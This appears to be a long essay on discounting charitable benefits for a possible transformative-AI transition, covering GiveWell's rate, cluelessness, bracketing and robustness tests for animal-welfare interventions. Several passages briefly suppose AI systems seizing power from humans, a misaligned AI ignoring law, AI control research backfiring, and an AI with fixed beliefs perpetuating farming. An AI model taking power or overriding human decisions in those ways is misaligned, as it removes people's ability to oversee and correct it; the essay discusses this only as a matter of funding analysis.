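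Vasco Grilo, who recommends donations to organisations working on invertebrate welfare, calculated how such cut-offs would affect the value of the Shrimp Welfare Project, which helps shrimp producers stun the animals before slaughter. His earlier estimate of the charity's cost-effectiveness assumed ten years of impact. Grilo allowed a year between the donation and a producer signing an agreement, and it takes another six to eight months to deliver a stunner and get it working, so the benefits begin about 1.58 years after the donation. Ignoring everything after year 5 leaves 3.42 of the ten years, or 34% of the value. A cut-off at year 10 leaves 8.42 years, or 84%.

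In this case, a smooth discount reduces the value more than the ten-year cut-off does. At a constant 10% hazard, the same ten years of impact keep about 54% of their value, because the risk applies to the early years too. A funder who used the ten-year rule as a simple approximation to 10% a year would overstate the charity's remaining value by more than half.

Grilo still thought the Shrimp Welfare Project was worth recommending under either cut-off. He would have dropped his other recommendations in the field because they all involve research and so take longer to help animals. But he does not share the short timelines behind the rule. He thinks it is plausible that the median time until AI can do all remote work is 20 years, and he considers an ordinary discount rate of 3% adequate.

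### Counting the same risk twice

Many organisations already discount for the possibility that the world changes, so a funder who applies a transition hazard to a charity evaluator's estimate may count the same risk twice.

In an internal note on its discount rate, GiveWell (2020) reached 4% by adding three parts. The first, 1.7%, reflects an expectation that people in poor countries will grow richer, so that a given percentage rise in income will do them less good later. The second, 1.4%, is for "temporal uncertainty", the yearly chance that the benefits are prevented by an unforeseen event or a longer-term change, such as a catastrophe, political instability or major changes in economic structure. The third, 0.9%, allows for benefits outside the model, such as better nutrition and less stress, that probably compound over time. GiveWell added nothing for a mere preference for benefits sooner.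 The researcher who gave an independent view favoured 6% but thought 4% reasonable.

GiveWell later paid Rethink Priorities to review its rate. *A review of GiveWell's discount rate* (2023) proposed 4.3%, mainly because Rethink Priorities expected faster economic growth. It kept the 1.4% for temporal uncertainty, with low confidence, and noted that related organisations used estimates of existential risk between 0.1% and 2.3% a year. GiveWell does not appear to have changed its rate since. In January, The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research, published *Evaluation 1 (brief) of "A review of GiveWell's discount rate"* (2026). The evaluator took 4% as GiveWell's rate and also recommended 4.3%, but stressed that the inputs were enormously uncertain. The September version of GiveWell's page about its cost-effectiveness models (GiveWell, 2026) gives no rate.

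Only the 1.4% resembles a hazard rate, and it covers part of what the funder means by a transition. In a blog post, GiveWell describes this kind of discount as allowing for "possible fundamental changes that would render the program ineffective". A funder who wants to use a 10% transition hazard should therefore first subtract from GiveWell's 4% whatever part of the 1.4% already accounts for the transition. If that is all 1.4 points, the combined rate is 12.6%. Adding 10% to the full 4% would give 14%, which double-counts the transition and cuts the estimated value of deworming by a further 17%.

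*GiveWell should use shorter TAI timelines*, a companion to the essay on misused rates, accounts for this overlap. In August 2022, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra gave a 50% chance of transformative AI (TAI) by 2040, which the essay converts into a hazard of 3.8% a year. That is 2.4 points more than GiveWell's 1.4%. But most of the 1.4% was probably meant for other dangers, so the essay raises the total discount rate by 3 points, to 7%. At that rate, deworming loses 45–46% of its estimated value.

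Forecast timelines have shortened since then. If we replace the 1.4% with the hazard of about 12% implied by the Metaculus median, deworming loses roughly four-fifths of its value. GiveWell's other recommendations would change less. When a donor asked about using a rate of around 10%, GiveWell replied that it did not expect its list of top charities to change.

A transition might also affect the part of the discount rate that reflects growing incomes. A commenter on the essay about timelines pointed out that if AI makes the beneficiaries much richer, extra income will be worth less to them. So a funder who expects a good outcome also has a reason to help people now, while they are poor. Coefficient Giving, a large grantmaker, gives rapid AI progress as a secondary reason for spending its global health money faster. It has also halved the cost-effectiveness it requires of those grants.

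### Lives saved before the transition

A law has to stay in force to produce next year's benefit, but once a bednet has prevented a child's death, the benefit no longer depends on whether the net distributor, the ministry or the donor survives the transition. Discounting the rest of the child's life for the risk that those institutions fail therefore undervalues the bednet, possibly by a large amount.

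Suppose a net saves a child who would live another 60 years without a transition, and the transition hazard is 10% a year. A funder who stops counting at the transition credits the net with only about 10 years of life. If one transition in ten kills everyone and the others leave lifespans unchanged, the right figure is about 55 years. If half of transitions kill everyone, it is about 35. The right figure depends on the chance that the transition ends the child's life. Hard cut-offs lead to the same mistake. Grilo noted that when an effect depends on someone living another 70 years, a five-year cut-off leaves 7% of its value and a ten-year cut-off 14%.

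The commenter on the timelines essay made much the same argument, and would discount life-saving work only for the risk of extinction or global catastrophe. The commenter added that a life saved now could be worth more than usual if the transition brings better health or longer lives. The essay's author agreed that the best guess for the life expectancy of someone alive today might then exceed 100 years. The net would be worth less if AI would have saved the same child anyway, but the commenter thought this unlikely because GiveWell's grants usually help people within a couple of years.

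GiveWell's 2020 note did not discount averted deaths. Rethink Priorities describes the practice in 2023 slightly differently, saying that GiveWell discounted health benefits only for temporal uncertainty, at 1.4%. That rate reduces the value of preventing a 30-year disability by just under a fifth. Most organisations still discount health and income at the same rate. Rethink Priorities found the arguments for this unconvincing and tentatively supported GiveWell's lower rate for health. *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kuruc, Jamison and colleagues, 2026) reports that the review's evaluators agreed with giving no weight to mere delay but disagreed about how to discount health.

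Most of the estimated value of GiveWell's top charities does not depend on income earned after the transition. According to GiveWell's *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* (December 2025), long-term income makes up 20–30% of their estimated benefits. GiveWell's *Malaria Consortium — ITN Campaign in Ondo State, Nigeria, 2025* attributes 41% of the modelled benefits of one distribution of insecticide-treated nets to averting deaths among young children, 32% to averting deaths among older people, and 27% to higher income in later life. The nets protect people for less than two years, so most of the deaths they prevent would have occurred in that time. Even if the transition wiped out every later gain in income, the campaign would keep 73% of its modelled value, minus an allowance for the chance that the transition kills the people the nets saved.

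### Set-up delays

The delay d should run from the day the funder pays to the day the benefit reaches someone. At a total hazard of 12%, each extra year of delay removes 11% of an option's value, compared with 2% in ordinary times, so leaving a year or two out of d matters more.

Estimates often leave out the time before an agreement exists. The extra year Grilo allows between donation and agreement is longer than the stunner takes to deliver. *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon* says that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to make a difference, though advocates tend to think of them as quick.

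Suppose the fast reform is such a campaign, and its benefits begin in year 4 instead of year 1. At a total hazard of 12%, its value falls from 739 to 516, below the slow programme's 592. The slow programme ranks first if the fast reform's benefits start later than about 2.8 years from now. If the slow programme is also delayed by three years, both options lose 30% and the fast reform stays ahead, because the ranking depends on the gap between their starting dates. The funder should therefore check both timetables with equal care, including the time needed to hire staff, negotiate and phase in the change.

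## Choosing a value for effects after the transition

The fast reform's 739 units, calculated at a total hazard of 12%, leave out everything it might do after the transition. Suppose it also changes the world afterwards, and that the change is worth either +5,000 or −5,000 units. The reform might become a precedent that protects new kinds of beings, or it might make an industry respectable enough to survive when it would otherwise have died out. If p is the probability of the good outcome, the reform's total expected value is

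739 + 5,000p − 5,000(1 − p) = 10,000p − 4,261

The total is negative when p is below about 0.43. If the funder is confident that p is between 0.45 and 0.55, the total is between 239 and 1,239, and the reform is better than doing nothing. If the funder can only say that p is between 0.40 and 0.60, the total could be anything from −261 to 1,739, so the reform could be better or worse than doing nothing.

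### Two reasons for writing zero

People who enter zero for post-transition effects may mean either that the effects will probably have vanished or that nobody can tell whether they will be good or bad. Only the first is a reason to discount, and the survival curve can represent it.

A strong enough belief of this kind makes the sign irrelevant. If the chance that anything carries over is s, the effects after the transition add or subtract at most 5,000s units, so they can outweigh 739 units only if s is above about 15%. A funder who is more than 85% sure that nothing will carry over can therefore back the reform without any view about p.

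Not knowing whether the effects are positive or negative is a different problem, and evidence that they will last makes it worse. If the funder learned that the reform's effects would certainly last, the full 5,000 units would be at stake, but the funder would know no more about p.

G. E. Moore suggested in 1903 that an act's remote effects fade away on their own, and J. J. C. Smart later compared them to the furthest ripples on a pond. Greaves rejects the comparison because an act's effects on who is born reach more people with each generation. These effects would end if the transition killed everyone, but they might continue if people survived it.

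### Zero by symmetry

A funder can also reach zero by setting p at exactly one half, so that the possible good and harm cancel in expectation. In *Cluelessness: Summary of the argument, why it matters, and counterarguments* (June 2026), Anthony DiGiovanni quotes the philosopher William MacAskill defending this for an act's effects on who gets born. MacAskill says that any act has a large chance of doing harm through these effects but an equal chance of doing more good than expected, so we can go back to the effects we can estimate.

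That works in Greaves's simple cases, but the stories about precedent and about a newly respectable industry are not mirror images of each other.

DiGiovanni adds that a new discovery would probably upset the balance. Suppose the funder starts at p = 0.5 and then notices that the reform's legal definition of an animal would exclude digital minds. This lowers p and is also some evidence about what else the funder has overlooked. If p falls to 0.42, the reform is worth −61 units.

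A believer in symmetry can answer that good and bad surprises are equally likely beforehand. One commenter, Robi Rahman, made the sharper argument that if we know which way our discoveries tend to go, we should correct our estimates in that direction and act on the result. DiGiovanni answered that our information suggests corrections in several directions, with no clear way to combine them, and that this is different from having no correction to make.

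DiGiovanni is right that not knowing the direction of the effects doesn't establish that good and bad outcomes are exactly equally likely, but the funder doesn't need that here. The reform is better than doing nothing if p is above 0.43, so a rough judgement that the two outcomes are about equally likely is enough, as long as the error is less than seven percentage points.

### A precise best guess

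The standard approach in decision theory is to estimate p as well as one can and use that estimate. In 2016 Greaves called this the sceptical response to complex cluelessness and accepted that it might be correct. In later work with MacAskill, which DiGiovanni summarises, she argued that unawareness poses no deeper problem for precise expected values than ordinary uncertainty does, because in both cases we lack information about what may happen but can still weigh the possibilities.

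Gregory Lewis gives a practical defence of best guesses in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*. In December 2017, he put a 10% chance on another EU country scheduling a referendum on leaving the EU or the euro before 2019, although he knew little about the politics of the 27 countries. None did, so his forecast had an error score of 0.02, on a scale where 0 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 0.5. He averaged about 0.23 over all his forecasts, compared with about 0.32 for the median forecaster on the same questions. Someone who had declined to name a probability would have had no basis for accepting bets that these forecasters could expect to win.

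Lewis infers that guesses about the long-run effects of charity are probably better than chance too, because they require a similar kind of thinking. He believes that donations to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets, do more good overall than donations to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to critically ill children. He says this belief depends much more on rough guesses about matters such as economic growth than on bednet trials.

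Lewis mainly argues that donors spend too much effort refining estimates of immediate benefits and too little on the fragile guesses that matter more. He calls a probability *fragile* if more thought would probably change it, and *resilient* if it would not. A funder may give both a coin toss and the reform a probability of 0.5, but a year of research would leave the coin at 0.5 and might move the reform to 0.3 or 0.7. The reform is worth −1,261 units at 0.3 and 2,739 at 0.7, so the research could change the decision.

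The usual objection to a single best guess is that the choice of number is arbitrary. The reform is worth 439 units at p = 0.47 but has negative value at p = 0.42, and the funder may have no reason to prefer one value of p to the other. DiGiovanni's objection is that the evidence does not favour the chosen number over many others, rather than that naming a number feels uncomfortable or difficult.

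He also doubts that the forecasting record carries over. Forecasters have shown that they can predict elections and resignations, but nobody has checked a guess about the total consequences of an act. Such guesses may depend on which possibilities occur to us, and our interests and social circles influence which ones do. Lewis grants that long-run guesses can't be tested against a known outcome. Lewis's evidence gives the funder good reason to put numbers on the next few years of politics, but much less reason to trust a difference between 0.42 and 0.47.

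### Ranges that leave options unranked

If no single p is justified, the funder can use a range. In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), DiGiovanni describes how to build one. We list the broad outcomes we can think of, add a catch-all for the rest, and divide each into more specific scenarios. We then weight the scenarios in every way the evidence allows and calculate an expected value for each weighting.

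Suppose the reform's good outcome has a two-in-three chance if future authorities answer to voters and a one-in-three chance if they do not. If the evidence allows any weighting of these two cases from 80:20 to 20:80, p ranges from 0.60 down to 0.40, and the total from 1,739 down to −261.

Under the *maximality rule*, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value on every admissible weighting. With p between 0.40 and 0.60, neither funding the reform nor doing nothing is better, and they are not equally good either. Greaves discusses several views about which choices are then permissible. A liberal criterion permits both, because neither is worse on every weighting. A restrictive criterion forbids both, because each is worse on at least one. On a third view, it is indeterminate which choices are permissible.

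In "Maximal Cluelessness", which Lewis quotes at length, Andreas Mogensen applied this approach to bednets and Make-A-Wish. He argued that the evidence about long-run effects is so ambiguous that a rational person's set of probability functions should include at least one on which Make-A-Wish is the better charity. If so, maximality does not rank bednets above Make-A-Wish. Mogensen conceded that nobody can prove a person's probabilities must be this spread out, and that his case rests largely on intuition.

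DiGiovanni's *unawareness argument* extends the conclusion to every choice. The June 2026 version has three premises:

1. To prefer A to B on impartial altruistic grounds, we must in some sense expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give A the higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no basis for expecting that idealised self to rank A above B, below it or level with it.
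3. Our understanding of the total consequences of any two acts is in fact that coarse.

It follows that impartial altruism gives us no reason to prefer any act to any other. The argument covers all consequences everywhere, so a funder cannot avoid this conclusion by pointing to the 739 units produced before the transition. It does not rule out other reasons for acting, such as honesty or compassion. DiGiovanni was asked whether people are always in this position, and replied that they probably are at present, but that much more evidence and better theory might change this for some choices.

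Richard Ngo objected that ordinary decisions also involve crude models and unforeseen possibilities, yet we aren't clueless about those decisions. DiGiovanni replies that our understanding is too coarse when the ranking depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the missing detail. That test is reasonable, but a funder applying it to the reform must first decide where the range ends. Moving each end by five points changes whether the reform is better than doing nothing, and the funder may have no better grounds for 0.40 than for 0.45. Lewis raises the same objection to sets of probabilities in general.

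Lewis also points out that a range of probabilities may never narrow. Suppose someone considers every possible bias for a coin, from always tails to always heads, and refuses to weight them. Even after a thousand flips, for almost any conclusion about the coin, some admissible starting view still supports it. In the same way, every new study could favour the reform, yet a few probability functions that barely change with new evidence could keep it unranked.

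Another objection is that a person with unranked options can lose value without gaining anything in return. The funder might swap the fast reform for the slow programme, since neither ranks above the other, and then swap back for a version of the fast reform worth 50 units less. Each swap looks permissible, but together they lose 50 units. DiGiovanni answers that this objection assumes a chooser must ignore what they have already given up, and he finds that assumption less plausible than his own first premise. In practice, the funder can avoid the loss by remembering the first swap and declining the second.

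In *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (2026), Ben West, who co-authored the advice examined here, disputes how severe unawareness is. West models it as a lack of time to work out what known facts imply, and argues that we can then estimate and bound it. This model fits a funder who has not yet thought through a legal definition, but it fits less well when the missing fact concerns a machine economy that nobody has observed.

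### Bracketing the unknown effects

With bracketing, the funder bases the decision on the 739 units and sets the later effects aside, without claiming that they are worth zero. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this common-sense idea into two formal rules. Both start with the separate beneficiaries of an act, which may be people, short episodes in people's lives, or regions of space and time.

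They illustrate the rules with bednets and wishes. In a slightly adjusted version of their example, a bednet is worth 10 to the child it saves, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they do not. The chance that resources run out is 30% if the donor pays for the wish and anywhere from 20% to 80% if the donor pays for the net. The wish then has a total expected value of 6, and the net has one between −60 and 30, so neither is better overall. (Kollin and colleagues start the range at 30%, but then the net can never be the better choice for future generations, and the donor is not clueless about them.)

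In *bottom-up bracketing*, the donor sets aside each beneficiary for whom they are clueless and adds up the effects on the rest. In this case, the donor sets aside future generations and chooses the net, by 10 to 1. In *top-down bracketing*, the donor looks for the largest groups of beneficiaries whose combined effects they are not clueless about. The two children form such a group, so the donor again chooses the net.

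The two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose a reform is certain to leave one group of animals 1 unit worse off. If the transition comes early, a second group gains 10 units and a third loses 5; if it comes late, the second loses 5 and the third gains 10. The reform produces a net gain of 4 units either way. But a funder with no idea when the transition will come is clueless about the effect on the second group and about the effect on the third. Bottom-up bracketing therefore counts only the first group's loss, so the funder rejects a reform that is certain to be better in total. Top-down bracketing avoids this mistake by counting all three groups together, which is why Kollin and colleagues prefer it.

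Bracketing differs from discounting later effects because, as Kollin and colleagues note, we can be more clueless about an earlier effect than about a later one. A funder who brackets should therefore leave out a political side effect next year if its sign is unknown, but count an effect after the transition if its sign is clear, as it might be if the reform prevents a particular lock-in.

DiGiovanni co-wrote the bracketing paper but doubts that there is a principled way to group the effects. For example, suppose the fast reform's later effects are a gain of 1,000 to 2,000 units for new kinds of beings and a loss of 1,000 to 2,000 units for farm animals. Together they range from −1,000 to +1,000, as before. If the funder treats everything after the transition as one group, the sign of its total effect is unknown, so bracketing ignores it and leaves 739 units in favour of the reform.

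If the funder considers the new beings and later farm animals separately, it knows the sign of the effect on each. Today's animals and the new beings together gain at least 1,739 units, while today's animals and later farm animals together lose at least 261. These two groups are equally good candidates for the largest group about which the funder is not clueless, but they support opposite decisions. Bracketing therefore justifies a value of zero for effects after the transition only if the funder has a reason to treat all beneficiaries in that era as one group.

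Both rules can also rank options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, which again can lead someone to accept a series of swaps that leaves them worse off. Kollin and colleagues show that a version of bracketing for sequences of choices avoids those losses. They conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over attempts to influence the far future.

### Comparing options when the probabilities disagree

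In August 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, held an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument. It drew 76 essays, according to *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, another author of the bracketing paper. They said their minds had not changed significantly, and they withheld an extra prize of up to $50,000. All three had already published work that takes cluelessness seriously, so their verdict is limited evidence about how well the argument stood up.

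The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even a person with a range of probabilities can rule some options out. Suppose the funder could also pay for a half-measure worth −200 units if p is 0.40 and 800 if p is 0.60. The half-measure is not the best of the three options at any p in that range. Tossing a coin between the full reform and doing nothing is worth about −131 at p = 0.40 and 870 at p = 0.60, and it beats the half-measure throughout the range. The funder therefore has a reason to reject the half-measure, although the choice between the full reform and doing nothing remains open.

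Clifton liked the argument but gave little weight to the options it does not rule out. An option can be uniquely best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another.

Magnus Vinding, who shared second place, proposed that one option can be better than another to a degree. He objected that under the maximality rule, a slight change in the range for p can abruptly change the verdict. If the funder's range runs from 0.42 to 0.60, the reform is unranked against doing nothing, because its value at the lower end is −61. If the lower end rises to 0.43, the reform's value there is 39, and it becomes strictly better than doing nothing.

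Vinding's example of a graded measure takes the midpoint of each option's range of expected values and divides the difference between the midpoints by the sum of the half-widths:

degree = (midpoint of A − midpoint of B) / (half-width of A + half-width of B)

The reform is better than doing nothing to degree 0.93 if p lies between 0.42 and 0.60, and to degree 0.74 if p lies between 0.40 and 0.60. The degree reaches 1, a full preference, when the reform is better than doing nothing at every p in the range.

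Aldred and Tremlett also published the judges' objections. Mogensen thought that maximality concerns whether someone should prefer A to B, which is a yes-or-no question, and he wanted a clearer account of what a degree of preference would be. Clifton thought that the ends of our real ranges are so vague that we could not say whether A is better than B even to some degree.

Clifton also objected that events common to both options can reverse their ranking. Suppose that on three admissible sets of probabilities, A is worth 0, 0 and 10, and B is worth 4 on each. The midpoints are 5 and 4, so A ranks higher. If an event worth 10, 0 and 0 on those sets will happen whichever option the funder chooses, including it changes A's values to 10, 0 and 10 and B's to 14, 4 and 4. The midpoints are then 5 and 9, so B ranks higher, although the difference in value between the options is unchanged on every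 set.

This is a serious fault in the formula, because the funder's choice should not depend on events it cannot affect. Taking the midpoint of the differences between A and B would remove the fault, but Clifton notes that the resulting rankings can be circular. Vinding's objection to the abrupt jump does not depend on either formula.

### What the funder would do under each policy

The table compares the fast reform with doing nothing and with the slow programme, whose effects before the transition were worth 592 units. It assumes that the slow programme also adds or subtracts 5,000 units after the transition, and that its chance of the good outcome may differ from the fast reform's.

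| Policy | Fast reform or nothing | Fast reform or slow programme |
|---|---|---|
| Zero by symmetry | Fast reform, by 739 | Fast reform, by 147 |
| Precise best guess | Fast reform if p is above 0.43 | Slow programme if its chance is 1.5 points higher |
| Range of 0.45 to 0.55 | Fast reform | Unranked |
| Range of 0.40 to 0.60 | Unranked | Unranked |
| Bracketing everything after the transition | Fast reform, by 739 | Fast reform, by 147 |
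| Degrees, with a range of 0.40 to 0.60 | Fast reform, to degree 0.74 | Fast reform, to degree 0.07 |

Under most of these policies, the fast reform is better than doing nothing. Choosing between the two projects is much harder. Their values before the transition differ by only 147 units, a 1.5 percentage point difference in the chance of a good outcome would cancel that, and few people would claim to estimate such chances that precisely.

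However, the two projects may share the same uncertainty. If the later effects of both depend on whether future authorities care about animals, any probability the funder considers for one also applies to the other. The effects after the transition then add the same amount to each project, and the fast reform is 147 units better on every admissible estimate. The funder should therefore check whether the unknown effects of the two projects differ before giving up on ranking them.

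### Do huge stakes settle the matter?

Some people argue that the world after the transition could last so long, or contain so many beings, that even a tiny chance of improving it outweighs every benefit before it. Suppose a billion units are at stake and the fast reform has a 1-in-10,000 chance of affecting the outcome. Its effects after the transition are then worth 100,000 × (2p − 1) units. They add 2,000 units if p = 0.51, nearly three times the 739 units from before the transition, but subtract 2,000 if p = 0.49.

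Higher stakes therefore make the sign more important without making it any clearer. With 5,000 units at stake, the reform was worth funding at any p above 0.43, so the whole range of 0.45 to 0.55 favored funding it. With an effective 100,000 at stake, p has to be above 0.496, and the same range gives a total anywhere from −9,261 to 10,739.

Vaintrob and West reply to the argument from stakes that most interventions could do harm about as easily as good. This is a good answer to anyone who moves directly from the size of the future to a recommendation, but it does not justify valuing the later effects at zero, because "about as easily" allows a small difference. If the good outcome has a 50.5% chance, the later effects are worth 1,000 units, more than everything before the transition. To keep the zero at stakes like these, Vaintrob and West must either show that good and harm are exactly balanced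 or defend bracketing.

Greaves counts even a very unlikely effect as foreseeable as long as the act changes its probability in a definite direction. A funder with good evidence of such a change could multiply it by the stakes in the usual way, so the small probability is not itself the obstacle.

Greaves and MacAskill think this condition holds for reducing the risks from AI. In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, they say that no reasonable set of probability functions would include one on which such work saves only 0.001 lives per $100, or one life per $100,000. If they are right, every admissible estimate is strongly positive and the argument from stakes succeeds without a precise probability.

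DiGiovanni thinks they underestimate how such work might backfire. His example is research on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems in check even if they have bad aims. He supposes that it could lower the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humans by as much as 2 percentage points, or raise that chance by as much as 1 point, perhaps because companies grow complacent. He says he made these numbers up. The example shows that the ranking disappears once the range includes harm, but not that a reasonable range must include it. The two sides disagree about which harmful scenarios are plausible enough to count, and larger stakes cannot resolve that disagreement.

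If the large unknown effects are worth zero in expectation, a funder can ignore them and act on any small consideration that remains. But if they are unranked, a further 50 units of certain benefit only moves the reform's range from between −261 and 1,739 to between −211 and 1,789, which still includes zero, so the funder still cannot say whether the reform is better than doing nothing.

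## Testing whether an intervention is robust

Vaintrob and West would let the funder count effects after the transition only if the intervention is robust, with strong reasons to expect good effects in at least a non-trivial share of transformed worlds and no similarly strong reasons to expect the opposite. To apply this standard to a real proposal, we can break it into four questions:

1. By what mechanism does the effect outlast the transition?
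2. In which transformed worlds does that mechanism still work?
3. Is the result good in those worlds?
4. What equally strong reason points the other way?

Questions 1 and 2 help the funder estimate s, the chance that anything carries over. Questions 3 and 4 help with p, the chance that whatever carries over is good. With 5,000 units at stake for good or ill, the effects after the transition have an expected value of

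s × 5,000 × (2p − 1)

Evidence that an effect will last is of little use without evidence that the effect is good. Suppose lawyers persuade the funder that the slow programme's law has an 80% chance of surviving the transition, but p could be anything from 0.40 to 0.60. The later effects are then worth between −800 and 800 units. If instead the law has a 20% chance of surviving but p lies between 0.60 and 0.70, they are worth between 200 and 400 units. That would raise the slow programme's total to between 792 and 992, which is more than the fast reform's 739 if the funder finds no similar evidence for the reform.

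As described so far, both options fail question 4, because the funder has no reason to think the good story about either option is much stronger than the bad one.

A funder who uses the test only to decide when to add later benefits will overlook foreseeable harm. If there are specific reasons to expect lasting damage and no equally strong reasons to expect lasting benefits, the funder should subtract the damage instead of counting the long-run effects as zero.

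The answer to question 4 also depends on how hard people have looked for objections. Vaintrob and West point out that many ideas for helping animals through the transition have had less than a month of research from everyone in the field combined. If nobody has found a serious objection to such an idea, that may only be because nobody has spent much time on it.

### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

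An intervention can fail to achieve the good result it aims for, or it can reliably produce a result that turns out to be bad. DiGiovanni's *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness* separates these two problems using a framework he credits to Anni Leskelä.

An intervention has *outcome robustness* if moving its target in the intended direction would be good overall. It has *implementation robustness* if it actually moves the target in that direction without causing enough harm elsewhere to outweigh the benefit.

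DiGiovanni's example of a doubtful outcome is humans settling space instead of a misaligned AI (one whose goals conflict with people's) doing so. He thinks it is unclear which is better because each description covers so many different futures.

DiGiovanni's example of doubtful implementation is work on AI safety. It could make AI companies complacent. It might also prevent an AI takeover but make human extinction more likely by another route, such as a great-power war fought with new weapons of mass destruction. He warns that people who have checked that an act affects its target often forget to check what else it affects.

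### Laws that keep farming going without demand

Vaintrob and West expect farm animals to lose their economic role eventually, as oxen lost theirs to tractors and messenger pigeons to the telegraph. But laws, perhaps enforced by AI, could keep factory farms running even after people stop eating animals. The US Department of Agriculture, for example, already has instructions to buy surplus farm products, which guarantees farmers some revenue even if nobody wants the meat. An international agreement that historical practices must be allowed to continue could also keep factory farms running.

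A purchase mandate creates a group of people who earn their living from it and will defend it. Vaintrob and West think parts of US law are unusually likely to survive the transition. The mandate would matter only if a government still followed its statutes and farming would otherwise have ended. If everyone is dead, or an AI has seized power and ignores the law, blocking the mandate makes no difference.

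In the worlds where the mandate does matter, the outcome is fairly easy to judge, because the animals would suffer without feeding anyone. The main doubt is what would replace the farms. Vaintrob and West consider wild animals the most likely source of animal suffering after the transition, and land that is no longer farmed may fill up with them. Someone who thinks most wild animals have terrible lives could therefore be less sure that closing the farms is an improvement.

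Implementation is harder to assess. A campaign against a law that nobody has proposed might give the farm lobby the idea. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a mandate will outlast the demand for meat. The campaign has a 20% chance of cutting this to 3%, and a 5% chance of alerting the lobby and raising it to 15%. The expected change is

0.20 × (−2) + 0.05 × 10 = +0.1 percentage points

On these invented numbers, the campaign makes the mandate slightly more likely. If the chance of alerting the lobby is 2% instead of 5%, the campaign makes the mandate 0.2 percentage points less likely. A funder can lower the risk of backfiring by preparing quietly and going public only when somebody introduces a bill, because by then the lobby already knows about the idea.

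Defeating a bill once may not be enough, because its supporters can bring it back, as they often did after land conservation referendums narrowly failed. The victory lasts beyond the transition only if the transition prevents supporters from trying again, or if the campaign wins something more durable, such as a rule that farm subsidies expire unless legislators renew them.

Vaintrob and West know of no specific opportunity of this kind, though they did not search for long. The goal does well on outcome robustness, but nobody can assess implementation without a particular law to oppose and a plan for opposing it. They note that many of these laws would be worth opposing even if the transition never came, so a campaign might be worthwhile for its pre-transition effects alone.

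### Animal-friendly values for AI systems

AI developers write documents that describe how a model should behave, and some developers use them to grade the model's answers during training. Some advocates want these documents to refer to "sentient beings" where they now refer to humans. Others are building tests and training data that reward concern for animals.

The change will matter after the transition only if it carries over from today's models to much more powerful ones. This could happen if developers copy the wording into new training methods, or use today's models to write training text for later ones. Vaintrob and West think that a long-term commitment from a developer, or a regulation, would last longer than an edit to one model's instructions. They also think changes are more likely to last if they put little burden on the developer. A model that refuses to explain how to cook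 veal might annoy customers, which would give the developer a reason to undo the change.

The research group CaML reports that it raised animal-compassion scores in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and that the effect persisted after standard fine-tuning, a later round of training. This is useful evidence that such values can survive further training of the same model, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would carry over to a successor that a company trains from scratch by a different method.

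Even if the values carry over, they may have little influence. A farmer who comes to care more about animals can't easily run a cruelty-free farm today, because it would struggle to compete without outside support. AI systems that spend resources on animals might similarly lose out to systems that don't. Or people and their institutions might stay in charge and leave AI systems few such decisions.

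Vaintrob and West also doubt that the outcome would always be good. They imagine a future in which animal farming would have died out anyway, but an AI with fixed beliefs about what is good for farm animals keeps it going. One reader asked whether they meant an AI that aims to reduce farmed animals' suffering and blocks the abolition of farming because abolition would leave it unable to pursue that goal. Another reader replied that a superintelligent AI capable of that kind of misunderstanding would almost certainly wipe out humanity anyway.

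That reply deals with the extreme case, but AI values can do harm without any misunderstanding. A model might faithfully apply a concern for animals that covers only large and familiar ones. Campaigners already face a version of this problem. If people who learn that pigs are intelligent switch from pork to chicken, more animals suffer, because a chicken provides much less meat than a pig.

Vaintrob and West prefer general values to specific rules about how to treat hens. General values have more outcome robustness because they leave room to correct mistakes about what animals need. But they probably have less implementation robustness, because checking whether a model follows a rule about cages is easier than checking whether it cares about every being that can suffer.

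Vaintrob and West think it is probably good for future AI systems to have animal-friendly values, but they doubt that today's work will produce those values. They would leave this work to people who are especially well placed to do it, and would not move money to it from other promising projects without a better case that the results will last and do good.

### A right to an unmodified genome

The Universal Declaration of the Rights of Mother Earth would give all beings a right not to have their genes modified in ways that threaten their integrity or healthy functioning. West gave this as an example of a rule that sounds good for animals but that he would not want to lock in. He guesses that it would stop people from modifying farm animals to feel less pain.

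This proposal does better than AI values on the first two questions. A right written into a constitution or treaty is hard to repeal, and it would apply to new species and new techniques in any world where courts still enforced it.

A legal right that protects animals from harmful modifications fails on outcome robustness, because whether it helps or harms them would depend on which modifications future farmers want and how judges interpret its wording. The right forbids only harmful modifications, so a court might allow a hen that feels less pain. But the court might instead forbid it, reasoning that pain is part of healthy functioning because it warns an animal of injury. The same right could also prevent real cruelty, for example by forbidding companies to engineer birds that grow too fast for their legs to carry them. If judges chose the harmful interpretation, the damage would be harder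 to undo because the right is hard to repeal.

An exception for changes that reduce suffering would answer West's objection. But the drafters would have to think of the exception before locking in the right, and there may be other exceptions nobody has thought of yet. Requiring a review of the right every ten years would help with those too, but it would also make the right easier to remove.

Blocking a purchase mandate leaves later decision-makers free to choose, so it is a good idea if they would probably make better choices than the mandate would require. Anyone who creates a permanent right has to be confident that it will still be a good rule when people know much more about animals and genetics.

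### Lock-in and pockets of predictability

In *Against cluelessness*, Schubert (2022) accepts that we know little about the long-run future in general, but argues that there are "pockets of predictability" where we can plausibly foresee the effects of our actions. His examples are reducing near-term risks to humanity's existence, influencing what AI might lock in, and strengthening the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence to do the most good they can. DiGiovanni finds related reasoning about lock-in in work by Greaves and MacAskill and by the philosopher Christian Tarsney.

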